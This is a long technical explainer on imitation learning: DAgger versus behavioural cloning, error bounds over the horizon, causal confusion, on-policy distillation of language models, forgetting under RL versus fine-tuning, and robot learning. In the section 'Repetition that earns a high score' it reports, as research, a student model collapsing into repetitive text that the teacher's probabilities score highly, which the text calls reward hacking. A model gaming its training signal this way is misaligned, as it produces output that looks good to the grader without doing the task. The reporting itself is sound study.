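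In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so it had never shown how to get over one from right beside it. More expert demonstrations again made no difference, but DAgger eventually learned to get unstuck because it trained on the expert's actions for the positions where its own policy got stuck.

DAgger's advantage over cloning was smaller in handwriting recognition, because a wrong guess affected only a small part of the next input. The program predicted each letter in a word from the letter's image and its own guess at the previous letter. Cloning got 83.6% of letters right and DAgger 85.5%.

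DAgger is demanding for the expert, which has to be available throughout training and choose actions in situations it would never have got into itself. Twenty rounds of the racing game took about 20,000 labels. A human expert has to say how far they would turn the wheel while the learner drives, without feeling the car respond. Other ways of correcting a learner's own attempts are easier for the expert, such as having a teacher model score every token a language model writes or having a person take over a robot's controls. The learner also has to make mistakes during training, which is harmless in a game but dangerous on a highway.

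### Counting spoiled episodes instead of wrong steps

The contrast between $\varepsilon T^2$ and $\varepsilon T$ was long the theoretical argument for interactive methods such as DAgger. But these bounds take the error rate as given and don't specify how many demonstrations a clone needs to reach it. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that cloning learns perfectly from one demonstration in the task Ross and Bagnell constructed to show that loss can grow quadratically with $T$.

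Foster and colleagues looked at the number of demonstrations directly and found a much smaller gap. Their proof counts the episodes in which the clone departs from the expert at least once. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. Until the first departure, the clone and the expert pass through the same situations, so the chance of a departure is the same whichever of them is acting. This means that the expert's recordings are enough to estimate it. A departure can cost no more than $R_{\max}$, the largest total reward an episode can give, so

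$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \le R_{\max} \times P(\text{at least one departure in an episode})$$

To see how quickly demonstrations reduce that probability, suppose there are a million candidate policies and one of them is the expert's. A candidate that departs from the expert in 2% of episodes would match 1,000 random demonstrations with probability $0.98^{1000}$, or about two in a billion. Even if nearly all the candidates were this bad, the chance that any of them matched all the demonstrations would be under 0.2%. This calculation doesn't depend on the length of the episodes.

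Foster and colleagues' general result has the same form. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the clone $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8 R_{\max}\, \frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. If the only reward is 1 for success, the horizon has no effect. If every step can earn 1, then $R_{\max} = T$ and the loss grows in proportion to $T$, as it does in DAgger's guarantee for recoverable tasks.

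The older analysis combined two worst cases that can't occur together. To estimate the error rate from demonstrations, it allowed for bad episodes in which the clone is wrong at nearly every step. To convert that rate into lost performance, it assumed only one mistake per bad episode, at the start. Each part of the argument is correct, but multiplying the two results overstates the loss.

The new result depends on four assumptions:

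- The set of candidate policies includes the expert's own policy.
- The policy uses the same parameters at every step, as neural networks normally do, so a longer episode doesn't mean more to learn.
- The expert is deterministic. With an expert that acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with $T^2$ when every step earns a reward, though interaction can't improve on this in the worst case either.
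- Training minimises the logarithmic loss. Adding up logarithms along an episode gives the logarithm of the whole episode's probability, so this loss controls errors at the level of episodes. Counting wrong actions works equally well if the clone fits every demonstration perfectly, but a small remaining error per step brings the horizon back.

Foster and colleagues also prove that, under these assumptions, no method can do better in general, even if it can question the expert and slips are recoverable. Suppose one episode in 1,000 takes place at night, when the driver follows a different rule. There is a 61% chance that 500 episodes include none at night. DAgger has no advantage here, because the learner's mistakes don't affect whether an episode takes place at night.

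This result differs from an earlier, more pessimistic one because of its assumption about parameters. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that learners that must learn the right action separately for every state and step can't avoid a loss proportional to $T^2$ in the worst case, even if they can query the expert. Knowing how actions change the state cut the growth to $T^{3/2}$ or less. Foster and colleagues show that DAgger can still beat cloning for such learners if mistakes are recoverable.

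### Longer episodes in practice

Foster and colleagues tested whether clones get worse as episodes get longer. The expert in each task was a trained neural network, which they cloned into a fresh network of the same design so that the clone could represent the expert. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's return was the same at every episode length.

In tests with episodes of 50 to 500 steps, clones of a simulated walking figure did about equally well at every length. Clones trained on the Atari game *Beamrider* improved slightly with longer episodes, perhaps because a longer demonstration contains more examples. In a simple driving task, the clones did slightly worse as episodes got longer.

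The exception was a language task in which a small transformer had to close a string of open brackets in the right order. The clones got clearly worse as the strings grew. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task getting harder, since the expert has to keep track of more brackets. As evidence, they show that a measure of the expert network's complexity also rose with length. This fits their theory but is an explanation after the fact. The experiments measured how the horizon affects cloning and didn't include DAgger, so they can't show which method is better.

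The most important assumption is that the clone can represent the expert. If the best available policy still makes mistakes at a rate of $\varepsilon$, the lost reward can again reach $\varepsilon T R_{\max}$, or $\varepsilon T^2$ when every step earns a reward. This probably applies to the games that made DAgger well known. A linear controller given an image of 25 by 19 pixels is unlikely to match a human driver exactly. The Mario expert was a planning program that could access the game's internal state and simulate the effects of its actions, while the learner received only features of the screen. DAgger's success in these games is therefore compatible with the newer theorem.

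### When the learner is always slightly off

A policy that chooses among words or buttons can match the expert exactly, but one that sets a steering angle almost never does. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, give a simple example in which a learner estimates a smooth curve from $n$ exact points. Its average error can be as small as about $1/n$, yet its chance of being exactly right at a new point can still be zero. Under Foster and colleagues' measure, such a clone departs from the expert in every episode, so their bound gives no guarantee.

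The outcome then depends on whether small deviations shrink or grow. Suppose the system is stable on its own, so a deviation of size $x$ shrinks to $0.9x$ in one step if the policy does not respond to it. If the policy responds by pushing $0.15x$ further in the same direction, the deviation becomes $1.05x$ and the system becomes unstable. After 100 steps the deviation is about 130 times its original size, and after 200 steps about 17,000 times.

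Simchowitz and colleagues prove that imitation error can grow exponentially with the number of time steps, $T$, even when the expert is smooth and deterministic. In their construction, the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially, both when the system is left alone and when the expert controls it. Yet any learner restricted to smooth, simple policies can have an error during execution at least $1.05^T$ times as large as the achievable error on the expert's data, up to a constant factor and a ceiling.

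The proof uses two systems that the learner can't distinguish using the recordings. Each system's expert makes corrections that keep that system stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate the expert. A simple policy that closely copies the expert must therefore destabilise one of the systems. The result covers every method that learns such a policy only from recordings, even if the recordings include rewards.

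Simchowitz and colleagues found several ways around the problem:

- *Action chunking*: the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out without looking at the state in between. While it isn't reacting, a stable system damps the deviation.
- *Diffusion policies*: these build an action step by step out of random noise, so their randomness can vary with the state in ways that simple policies don't allow.
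- *Varied demonstrations*: if the expert's data cover a wide enough spread of states, even plain cloning learns the right corrections.

In a simulation of the hard case, plain cloning accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy did better, and chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. Applying no control eventually beat every learned policy, which shows how misleading the recordings were.

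Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for some systems that are unstable when left alone, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth in error. These results describe worst cases, however. Clones trained on Foster and colleagues' simulated walker, which also had continuous actions, did no worse at 500 steps than at 50.

### When the learner is smaller than the expert

Developers often want a small network to imitate a large one, but the small network may be unable to represent the expert's policy. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that interaction has a separate advantage in this case, because it reduces what the learner has to represent.

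In a building with 1,000 junctions where left and right are equally good, an expert may have an arbitrary habit at each one. A clone of the expert has to learn every habit, and there are $2^{1000}$ possible combinations. The expert's *value function*, which gives the expected return from each action if the expert takes over afterwards, is much simpler because it is the same for both directions at each junction.

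But a learner that knows how good each action is, and not which actions the expert usually takes, will go where the expert never went. Suppose the expert always turns left at some junction. Turning right leads to a door with two buttons, only one of which opens it. The recordings never show this door. A learner that treats left and right as equal goes right half the time and then presses the wrong button half the time, so it fails in a quarter of its attempts, however many recordings it has. Viano and colleagues prove that a large class of methods loses at least this much in a task with three states. Asking the expert once, at the door, which button to press would solve the problem.

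Their algorithm, OVI, asks such questions. It learns the policy for one step of the episode at a time:

1. Run the policy already learned for the earlier steps, and ask the expert what it would do in the states this leads to.
2. Among the candidate value functions, find the one by which the expert's actions look best compared with the learner's.
3. Shift the policy's probabilities towards the actions that this value function rates highly.
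4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and average the resulting policies.

The algorithm receives no rewards. If the learner and expert differ little even under the least favourable candidate value function, they must also differ little under the true one, so their returns must be close.

Viano and colleagues compare what a learner can achieve with different kinds of knowledge. In the table, "yes" means the number of demonstrations or questions stays manageable in every task that meets the assumption.

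| The learner can represent | Recordings only | Questions to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| The reward function | No | No |
| The expert's value function | No | Yes (OVI) |
| The expert's policy | Yes (cloning) | Yes (DAgger) |

Being able to represent the reward is not enough, because the reward identifies good states but not the actions that lead to them.

The experiments testing this idea used four small control tasks. The expert networks had two layers of 64 units each, and the learners had between 2 and 64 units per layer. The offline methods received ten demonstrations, and the interactive ones had ten rounds of questions. Cloning and DAgger both did well at full size but got worse as the learner shrank. OVI did better than both at every size, and still did well with two units per layer. DAgger also asks questions, but it uses the answers to copy actions rather than to learn values, so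 its decline shows that asking questions wasn't enough to make up for a small network.

OVI's guarantee allows the number of questions to grow with at least the fifth power of the horizon, far faster than for cloning or DAgger. The experiments used a simplified version of OVI with a single policy for all steps. Viano and colleagues suggest that similar benefits could explain why language models learn well from a teacher's feedback on their own text, but they leave testing this to future work.

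### What decides whether interaction helps

These results answer different questions, so they do not contradict each other. The table compares them for tasks with a reward of up to 1 at every step.

| Situation | Loss from cloning as $T$ grows | Effect of questions to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Separate choices, shared parameters, learner can represent a deterministic expert | At most in proportion to $T$ | No improvement in the worst case |
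| A separate policy for every step | Up to $T^2$ | Reduces this to $T$ if slips are recoverable |
| Continuous actions, smooth and simple policy | Exponential in some tasks | Can supply corrections that the recordings lack |
| Learner can't represent the expert | Up to $T^2$ for a given error rate | Can help if the learner can represent the expert's values |

Cloning is safest when the learner can follow the expert's path exactly, because then it never needs to know how to act off that path. A learner that makes a small error in every steering angle, or whose network is too small to reproduce everything the expert does, will leave the path sooner or later. The expert's answers are then useful, provided the learner can still get back. Foster and colleagues themselves expect interaction with the expert to help in practice, and consider the usual theoretical assumptions too coarse to show when.

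### The expert's skill as a ceiling

All these guarantees compare the learner with the expert. Foster and colleagues don't assume that the expert is good, so a learner that perfectly imitates a poor driver would meet the guarantees and still drive poorly.

A clone can sometimes outperform the expert it copies. Suppose an expert knows the code of the 20-choice lock but presses the wrong button 5% of the time at each choice. The expert opens the lock in only 36% of its attempts, but a clone that has seen enough attempts and always takes the expert's most common choice opens it every time. Copying the most common choice can remove random mistakes but not consistent ones. If the expert always takes a detour, the recordings don't show that a shorter route exists.

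Small imperfections in demonstrations may hardly matter. In *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026) trained policies to imitate optimisation programs that assigned arriving patients to physicians. When the programs were allowed to stop once a solution was within 2% of the best possible, the learned policies were about as good as those trained on nearly perfect demonstrations, with roughly half the computation.

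### Actions without their reasons

A clone can also fail because it predicts the expert's action from the wrong input. Suppose a driver in city traffic is moving or standing still, and switches between the two at 2% of time steps. A policy that receives its previous action as an input can match the driver 98% of the time by repeating that action. Once it stands still, it never moves again. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and says it is widespread among policies that see a history of observations.

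This is a special case of a more general problem. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) shows, in several control benchmarks and in realistic driving data, that giving a clone more information can make it worse, because some of the extra information predicts the expert's action without causing it. In the traffic example, a policy that watched the traffic lights could match the driver every time, so training with enough data and a perfect fit would select it. Imperfect training may select a policy that follows the easier rule. De Haan and colleagues find the right rule by letting the learner act in the environment or by questioning the expert, since either can separate real causes from coincidences.

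More data can't help if the learner never sees the information behind the demonstrator's choices. Suppose a doctor looks at X-rays and prescribes antibiotics to the 30% of patients who have pneumonia. If the clone learns from written records that leave out the X-rays, the closest it can come to imitating the doctor is to prescribe antibiotics to 30% of patients at random.

A model trained to imitate doctors from their records may mistake its own actions for evidence. If everyone in the records who received antibiotics had pneumonia, the model may prescribe antibiotics, treat that prescription as evidence of pneumonia, and choose its next steps on that basis. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls such errors delusions and traces them to hidden factors that influence both the expert's actions and what happens afterwards. It proposes training the model to treat its own actions as interventions,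 which provide information only through their effects. The problem doesn't arise if nothing relevant is hidden, and it becomes negligible if the observations reveal enough about the expert's reasons.

Gawas and colleagues compared experts that knew in advance which patients would arrive with experts that planned for a range of possible arrivals. The learner didn't know who would arrive, and it consistently did better when it imitated the experts that didn't know either. DAgger brought worthwhile gains mainly with the experts that knew the arrivals. Its queries to the expert can correct some of the errors caused by the expert's hidden knowledge, but they don't give the learner that knowledge.

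*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) notes that a learner that observes different things from the expert may need a different policy to get the same return. For example, a doctor without an X-ray should order one, but the expert in the records already had the X-ray and never needed to order it. If the expert were queried using DAgger, they would look at the X-ray and answer "antibiotics" or "no antibiotics". A learner rewarded for its patients' recovery could discover the value of ordering an X-ray, but only if it tried ordering one.

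## Grading the learner's own attempts step by step

Imitation and trial and error differ in two ways at once. A clone trains on someone else's attempts and gets a target at every step, while a reinforcement learner trains on its own attempts and usually gets one score at the end. If one method beats the other in an experiment, either difference could be the reason. DAgger had already separated the two by asking an expert about situations the learner got itself into, and language models make the same separation easy:

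| Method | Who writes the attempts | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (cloning) | A person or another model | Every token |
| Reinforcement learning | The learner | Usually one score per attempt |
| On-policy distillation | The learner | Every token |

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares three training methods to ways of learning chess. Supervised fine-tuning is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and finding out only who won. On-policy distillation is like playing while a strong player rates each of your moves.

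### A score for every token

A *student* model writes an answer, and a program runs a *teacher*, usually a larger or better-trained model, over the same text. The teacher writes nothing. For each token $y_t$ that the student chose after the text $s_t$, the program compares the two models' probabilities:

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_S(y_t \mid s_t)$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.06, the token's score is log(0.06/0.6), or −2.30. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the score is +0.41. The program uses these scores as the advantages in an ordinary policy gradient, whereas GRPO uses one number for the whole answer.

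Averaged over the student's own choices, the score is minus the KL divergence between student and teacher. Suppose the student chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the teacher's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The average score is 0.6 × 0.41 + 0.4 × (−1.39), or −0.31. It reaches its maximum of zero only when the two models agree exactly. At any given point in the text,

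$$\nabla\, \text{KL}(\pi_S \,\|\, \pi_T) = \sum_a \nabla \pi_S(a) \log \frac{\pi_S(a)}{\pi_T(a)} + \sum_a \nabla \pi_S(a) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[A\, \nabla \log \pi_S\big]$$

The second sum is zero because the probabilities always add to 1. Following the policy gradient with these advantages therefore moves the student towards the teacher. Researchers call this quantity the *reverse* KL because it averages over the student's tokens, whereas the *forward* KL averages over the teacher's.

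In one of Thinking Machines' examples, the student is asked how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan. The answer is zero because they melt, but the student treated the question as arithmetic. The tokens that began a wrong line of reasoning got the largest penalties. The wrong final answer got no real penalty because it followed naturally from the tokens before it. Scoring each token thus assigns credit much more precisely than a single score for the whole answer, but the scores measure how plausible each token is as a continuation, not whether it is true.

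Alibaba's Qwen team published a comparison in 2025, which Thinking Machines reproduce. AIME is the mathematics competition from earlier sections, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's answers | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
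| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Thinking Machines got a similar result with their own setup. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 400,000 worked answers, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised it to 70% in about 150 updates. Extrapolating from a trend, they estimate that further supervised fine-tuning would have needed about 2 million examples to reach 70%. By that estimate, on-policy distillation used a ninth of the computation if the examples already existed, and a thirtieth if the teacher still had to write them. These comparisons exclude the computation used to train the teacher.

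### Repetition that earns a high score

A teacher may assign high probabilities to the next words of a bad answer that it would never have begun itself, so the reverse KL can be low even when the answer is bad. Thinking Machines nevertheless call the reverse KL "unhackable", arguing that a low value always means behaviour that the teacher considers probable. *SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same claim.

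Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* that grading a student's own attempts step by step can ruin the student. They trained two small students on mathematics, each with a different teacher, and tested them on AIME problems from 2024 to 2026.

| Model | Correct | Cut off at the length limit | Severely repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| First student, before | 20.9% | 12.5% | 0% |
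| First student, after | 37.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| First student's teacher | 39.3% | 13.8% | 0% |
| Second student, before | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Second student, after | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |
| Second student's teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |

The problem was visible in the teachers' scores even before training, but not in the training loss, which fell smoothly in both runs. Cui and colleagues ranked each untrained student's answers by their average score. High-scoring answers were shorter and more often correct for the first teacher-student pair, but longer and more repetitive for the second, even though that teacher's own answers are almost never repetitive.

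This is probably because repetition is easy to predict. Once a sentence has appeared five times, both models assign high probability to a sixth occurrence, so its tokens score close to zero. A real attempt at a hard problem scores lower than the loop because the models' probabilities differ at many points, which pulls its average below zero. This is reward hacking, with the teacher's probabilities as the proxy.

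Larger teachers from the same family produced the same failure. With the original teacher, ignoring every answer that reached the length limit raised average accuracy on four competitions from 10.2% to 13.2%, even though only about a tenth of the answers still contributed to training. A student that began with some supervised fine-tuning never collapsed and reached 16.4%, though it also started out better.

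*Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a different collapse, in which the student's choices became almost deterministic. This lowered the reverse KL without teaching the student to reason like its teacher. Training with the forward KL remained stable.

The score has no lower limit, which is part of the difficulty. A token with a probability of 0.6 for the student and one in a million for the teacher scores −13.3. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) proves that, under the reverse KL, even a small difference between two sources of attempts can change the average update by an arbitrarily large amount. The forward KL doesn't have this problem. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that reverse-KL training is usually unstable. In a small simulation, *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) found the signal unreliable mainly when the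 teacher's probability was spread over many tokens.

### Skills without facts

The choice between forward and reverse KL also affects what a student can learn. Suppose a question has a one-word answer, to which the student gives a probability of 0.001 and the teacher 0.95. With the forward KL, the gradient on that word's raw score is 0.95 − 0.001, or 0.949. With the reverse KL, the gradient is proportional to the student's probability for the word. If there is only one alternative, the gradient is about 0.01, so the student barely learns an answer it considers very unlikely.

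In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) tested this with invented facts. Each fact was a table that assigned a random digit to every pair of digits, so a model could only memorise it. The students knew 20 tables and could apply them in a chain, with each step using the result of the one before. One teacher knew five more tables. Another knew only the original 20 but could also solve branching problems, which require working out several parts separately and then combining them.

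After on-policy distillation with the reverse KL, students of the second teacher solved 79.1% of branching problems whose structure was absent from both models' training. A control group whose teacher had no extra skill solved 0.7%. Students of the teacher with the extra tables answered only 13.1% of questions about those tables. These figures are averages over four models.

Tang and Yang then varied the loss and the source of the text separately. Switching to the forward KL raised accuracy on the new tables from 11% to 54% for one model and from 33% to 94% for another. Accuracy was almost the same whether the student or the teacher had written the text. On the branching problems, training on the student's own attempts gave higher accuracy in three of four comparisons. Learning new facts therefore depended mainly on the loss, while training on its own attempts helped the student carry out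 several steps in the right order.

Real tasks showed the same pattern. Tang and Yang trained a teacher on 809 questions about events of 2026, after which it answered 84.6% of them correctly. Its student's score fell from 11.3% before distillation to 9.6% afterwards. By contrast, distillation from a mathematics teacher raised its student's score on 201 new competition problems from 17.4% to 23.9%.

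It is uncertain whether such skills are new, as it is for reinforcement learning. Cui and colleagues gave the original student up to 1,024 attempts at the doubtful problems and, in their successful runs, found no problem that only the trained student could solve. Tang and Yang's original students could also have had the branching skill already but used it very rarely. But Tang and Yang cite a result from Qwen that suggests such skills can be new. On-policy distillation raised the share of problems a model solved within 64 attempts, while reinforcement learning from the same starting point did not.

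### Thousands of scores, much the same lesson

Grading every token of a 7,000-token answer gives the student 7,000 scores instead of one for the whole answer. In *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation*, Yao, Dou and Liu (2026) tested how much the extra scores help. They saved 64 attempts at a single mathematics problem and trained copies of a small student on the first 128 to 7,168 tokens of each attempt. Training on more than the first 1,024 tokens hardly improved accuracy on other problems.

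Yao and colleagues tested whether the later tokens contained nothing useful or repeated what the earlier ones taught. They trained four copies of the student, each on a different block of 1,024 tokens. Each copy closed about 92% of its gap with the teacher on its own block, so even the last block was useful. Each also closed between 47% and 70% of the gap on blocks it had not trained on, which suggests that the blocks teach much of the same material. The number of scored tokens, like the maximum number of bits in a written comment, is therefore a poor measure of how much a student can learn.

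Yao and colleagues used this overlap to save computation. They stopped each batch of attempts at a random length, usually short but sometimes long enough that training still included some late tokens. In mathematics, this gave slightly higher accuracy than full-length attempts while using about 45% of the computation per update. In programming, it gave competitive results using about 60%.

### A model that grades itself after seeing the error

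On-policy distillation needs a better model as the teacher, and a developer working on the best available model doesn't have one. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use the same model in both roles. Their method, SDPO, works as follows:

1. The model attempts a problem $x$.
2. The environment returns feedback $f$, such as an error message that names the line where a program divided by zero. If another attempt at the same problem succeeded, the program uses that attempt as the feedback.
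3. The program adds the feedback to the prompt and runs the model over the original attempt again, without writing a new one.
4. Each token's advantage is the change in its log-probability:

$$A_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In one example, the model had to write a function that returned all the numbers up to $n$, and its code included $n$ itself. The feedback was "Don't include n." With this sentence in the prompt, most tokens in the old answer kept about the same probability, and the negative scores were concentrated on the mistake. The feedback contained no corrected code, but the model's existing Python ability was enough to connect the feedback to the right place.

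On competitive programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and needed a quarter as many attempts to match GRPO's final score. It can also learn when every attempt fails, because failed attempts still produce error messages. On problems the model almost never solved, SDPO found solutions in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling. The benefit grew with model size, perhaps because larger models are better at locating their own mistakes.

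SDPO had a smaller advantage over GRPO when the only feedback was a successful attempt at the same problem. Across science questions and tool-use tasks, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO averaged 66.6%, though GRPO did better in biology.

Liu and colleagues' method, SRPO, has the model write its own feedback. After an attempt, the model summarises what went wrong in a few bullet points, which go at the start of the prompt when it scores its attempts. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 73.3% on AIME 2024 and fixed 31.2% of the software bugs in SWE-bench Lite, with roughly a quarter of GRPO's computation. Unlike an error message, which comes from running the program, a written critique depends on the model's diagnosis, so if the model misidentifies the faulty step, every token gets a score based on that mistake.

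### When a better teacher makes the student worse

*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) proves that, with the reverse KL, a small step towards a model that has seen the error message may not improve the student, even though that model should do better than one that hasn't seen it. The paper's counterexample has three possible answers. The table's last two columns show how fast an idealised small update changes each answer's probability.

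| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | +0.128 | +0.25 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.643 | −0.40 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | +0.515 | +0.15 |
| Average reward | | 0.275 | 0.325 | −0.194 | +0.05 |

The student gives the mediocre answer nine times as often as the teacher does, so minimizing the reverse KL quickly lowers that answer's probability. Most of the lost probability goes to the bad answer, because how much each answer's probability changes depends on how often the student already gives it. Minimizing the forward KL moves every probability straight towards the teacher's, so the average reward rises.

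If the teacher stayed fixed and the student were able to match it exactly, minimizing the reverse KL would also eventually make the student match the teacher, and the average reward would recover to 0.325. But in self-distillation the teacher is usually a copy of the student that changes during training, so an update that makes the student worse can also make the next teacher worse.

Agrawal and colleagues also object that the usual update is based on each token's own score and leaves out the token's effect on what follows. In their example, a student picks one of three first moves at random, as its teacher does. After move *a*, the student can't fully match the teacher's next choice. The usual update doesn't change the probabilities of the first moves. The full gradient, which includes the effect on later choices, makes *a* less likely and raises the probability of *b*, which earns the reward,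 from 1/3 to 2/5. But if *a* had earned the reward, the same update would have lowered the student's return from 1/3 to 1/5. The example therefore proves that the usual update omits an effect, but it doesn't prove that including the effect generally helps.

The experimental evidence is also mixed. Thinking Machines tried counting later tokens and saw no improvement, but Agrawal and colleagues found a clear improvement on materials science questions.

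DistIL uses the forward KL on the student's attempts and also penalizes each token for later disagreement with the teacher. The DistIL paper describes it as a version of DAgger in which the expert gives a probability for each possible action instead of naming one. It can also learn from samples of the teacher's answers, so the teacher could be a person or a model whose probabilities aren't available.

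After five hours of training on science questions, DistIL averaged 76.1%, SDPO 73.0% and GRPO 71.1%. A harder test used 738 mathematics problems, chosen because a small model had failed them hundreds of times. GRPO learned nothing from these problems, while the other methods had access to correct solutions. DistIL raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 50.3% to 55.3%, while SDPO lowered it to 49.6% and supervised fine-tuning on the solutions lowered it to 43.1%.

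### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Supervised fine-tuning can also damage abilities unrelated to the new task. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained models on one task at a time and tested them on others, including mathematics and safety. Each cell in the table gives Llama-3.1-8B's change on the trained task, followed by its average change on the other tasks, both in percentage points.

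| Trained task | Supervised fine-tuning | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | +25.2 / −27.8 | +17.8 / −7.7 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| General knowledge | +11.1 / −38.5 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | +25.5 / −36.4 | +7.5 / +0.8 | +60.4 / +0.5 |

The supervised examples came from a larger Llama model, while REINFORCE and GRPO used the learner's own attempts. Chen and colleagues tested whether GRPO's group average or its penalty for drift, rather than the source of the training data, could explain the difference in forgetting. Removing the penalty had little effect, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. REINFORCE, which didn't compare attempts with a group average, learned less than GRPO but forgot almost as little.

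They then changed the supervised data. Fine-tuning the model on correct answers it had written before training still caused severe forgetting. But when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it matched or beat ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the new task and forgot little or nothing. To prevent severe forgetting, the answers had to come from the current model or a recent version of it.

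*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reached the same conclusion in a different way. To test whether GRPO forgets less because it discourages wrong answers as well as encouraging right ones, the paper compared four methods on chemistry questions. Two trained on the model's own attempts and two on other models' answers, and one method in each pair also learned from wrong answers. Both methods that used the model's own attempts preserved its earlier abilities better, even though one of them used the reward only to select the model's current correct answers for training.

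Their explanation is that a task usually has many good solutions, and a model that practises on its own attempts finds one close to what it already does. In a small experiment, a network had to show whether a pictured digit was even or odd by naming a digit, and any even digit counted as correct for an even picture. Suppose that for an even picture the network gives "4" a probability of 0.3, "8" a probability of 0.1 and odd digits the remaining 0.6. Training it only on its own correct answers leads to 0.75 for "4" and 0.25 for "8", with a KL divergence from the original of log(1/0.4), or 0.92. Training it on a supervised label of "8" leads to a probability of 1 for "8", with a divergence of log(1/0.1), or 2.30. Both solutions are perfectly accurate, but the second requires a much larger change.

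In this experiment, the KL divergence from the original network on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which correct labels would require the smallest change, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So training on a model's own attempts is one way to keep it close to the original, but not the only one. In language models, the KL divergence explained only 71% of the variation, and Chen and colleagues report that the relationship didn't always hold in their experiments.

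There is less direct evidence about generalisation. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025), which both teams cite, found that reinforcement learning carried over better to unfamiliar versions of a task than supervised fine-tuning, but the two methods differed in both the source of the attempts and the kind of feedback. The distillation experiments come closer to separating these factors, because their students never received a reward for a correct answer. Tang and Yang's students usually did better on unfamiliar branching problems when they practised on their own attempts, even with the same teacher and loss. DistIL improved on new competition problems using the same solutions that made a supervised model worse. A reward for correct answers therefore isn't necessary for this kind of generalisation, though it may still help.

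## Learning to control physical machines

A robot learning to plug in a charger gets far fewer attempts than a language model, which can restart from the same prompt thousands of times. Each of the robot's attempts also moves real objects, while a language model's wrong answer uses only computation. These differences change what feedback the robot gets and how much it can learn from it.

### What a physical task does to feedback

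The robot-learning survey *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam et al., 2026) describes a robot whose gripper closes on a cup without securing it. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grip may have been wrong for that cup, or the arm may have moved too late. A reward of 0 fits all three explanations, so it doesn't show what to change.

Sensors also make learning harder because they miss relevant information. A camera shows a cup's shape but not its weight or how slippery it is. Two situations that look identical can need different amounts of force, so the same action succeeds in one and fails in the other, which looks to the learner like noise in the reward. The grader may also lack information, for instance if it has to judge from a distant image whether the cup is clean.

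The robot's actions also change what it senses next. Reaching for the cup can hide it from the camera, and pushing it gently can show how heavy it is. A robot with a poor policy, like the walking robot that falls at its second step, gets feedback mostly about its own failures.

The effects of a robot's actions are often delayed. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) trained robots that take 50 actions a second. The hardest part of each task lasted 5 to 20 seconds, or 250 to 1,000 steps, with a reward only at the end. With temporal-difference learning, a reward 500 steps away may need 500 updates to reach the first action, or 50 if the policy chooses ten steps at a time. Two methods that chose single steps failed to learn to insert an Ethernet plug, and Xu and colleagues attribute this to the delay.

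Attempts on a physical machine take time and wear it out. Xu and colleagues used 400 to 1,000 episodes per task, whereas *DeepSeekMath* used about 9 million answers. A success-or-failure verdict carries at most one bit, so the verdicts on 1,000 episodes carry at most 1,000 bits.

A failed attempt can also break something or leave objects where the robot can't reach them, so someone has to reset the scene. In one experiment, five minutes of practice took about 40 minutes in all. The person who resets the scene also decides which situations the rewards cover. Xu and colleagues often started episodes just before the difficult part, for example with the robot already holding both ends of a zip tie. Success rates were lower when the robot had to do the whole task.

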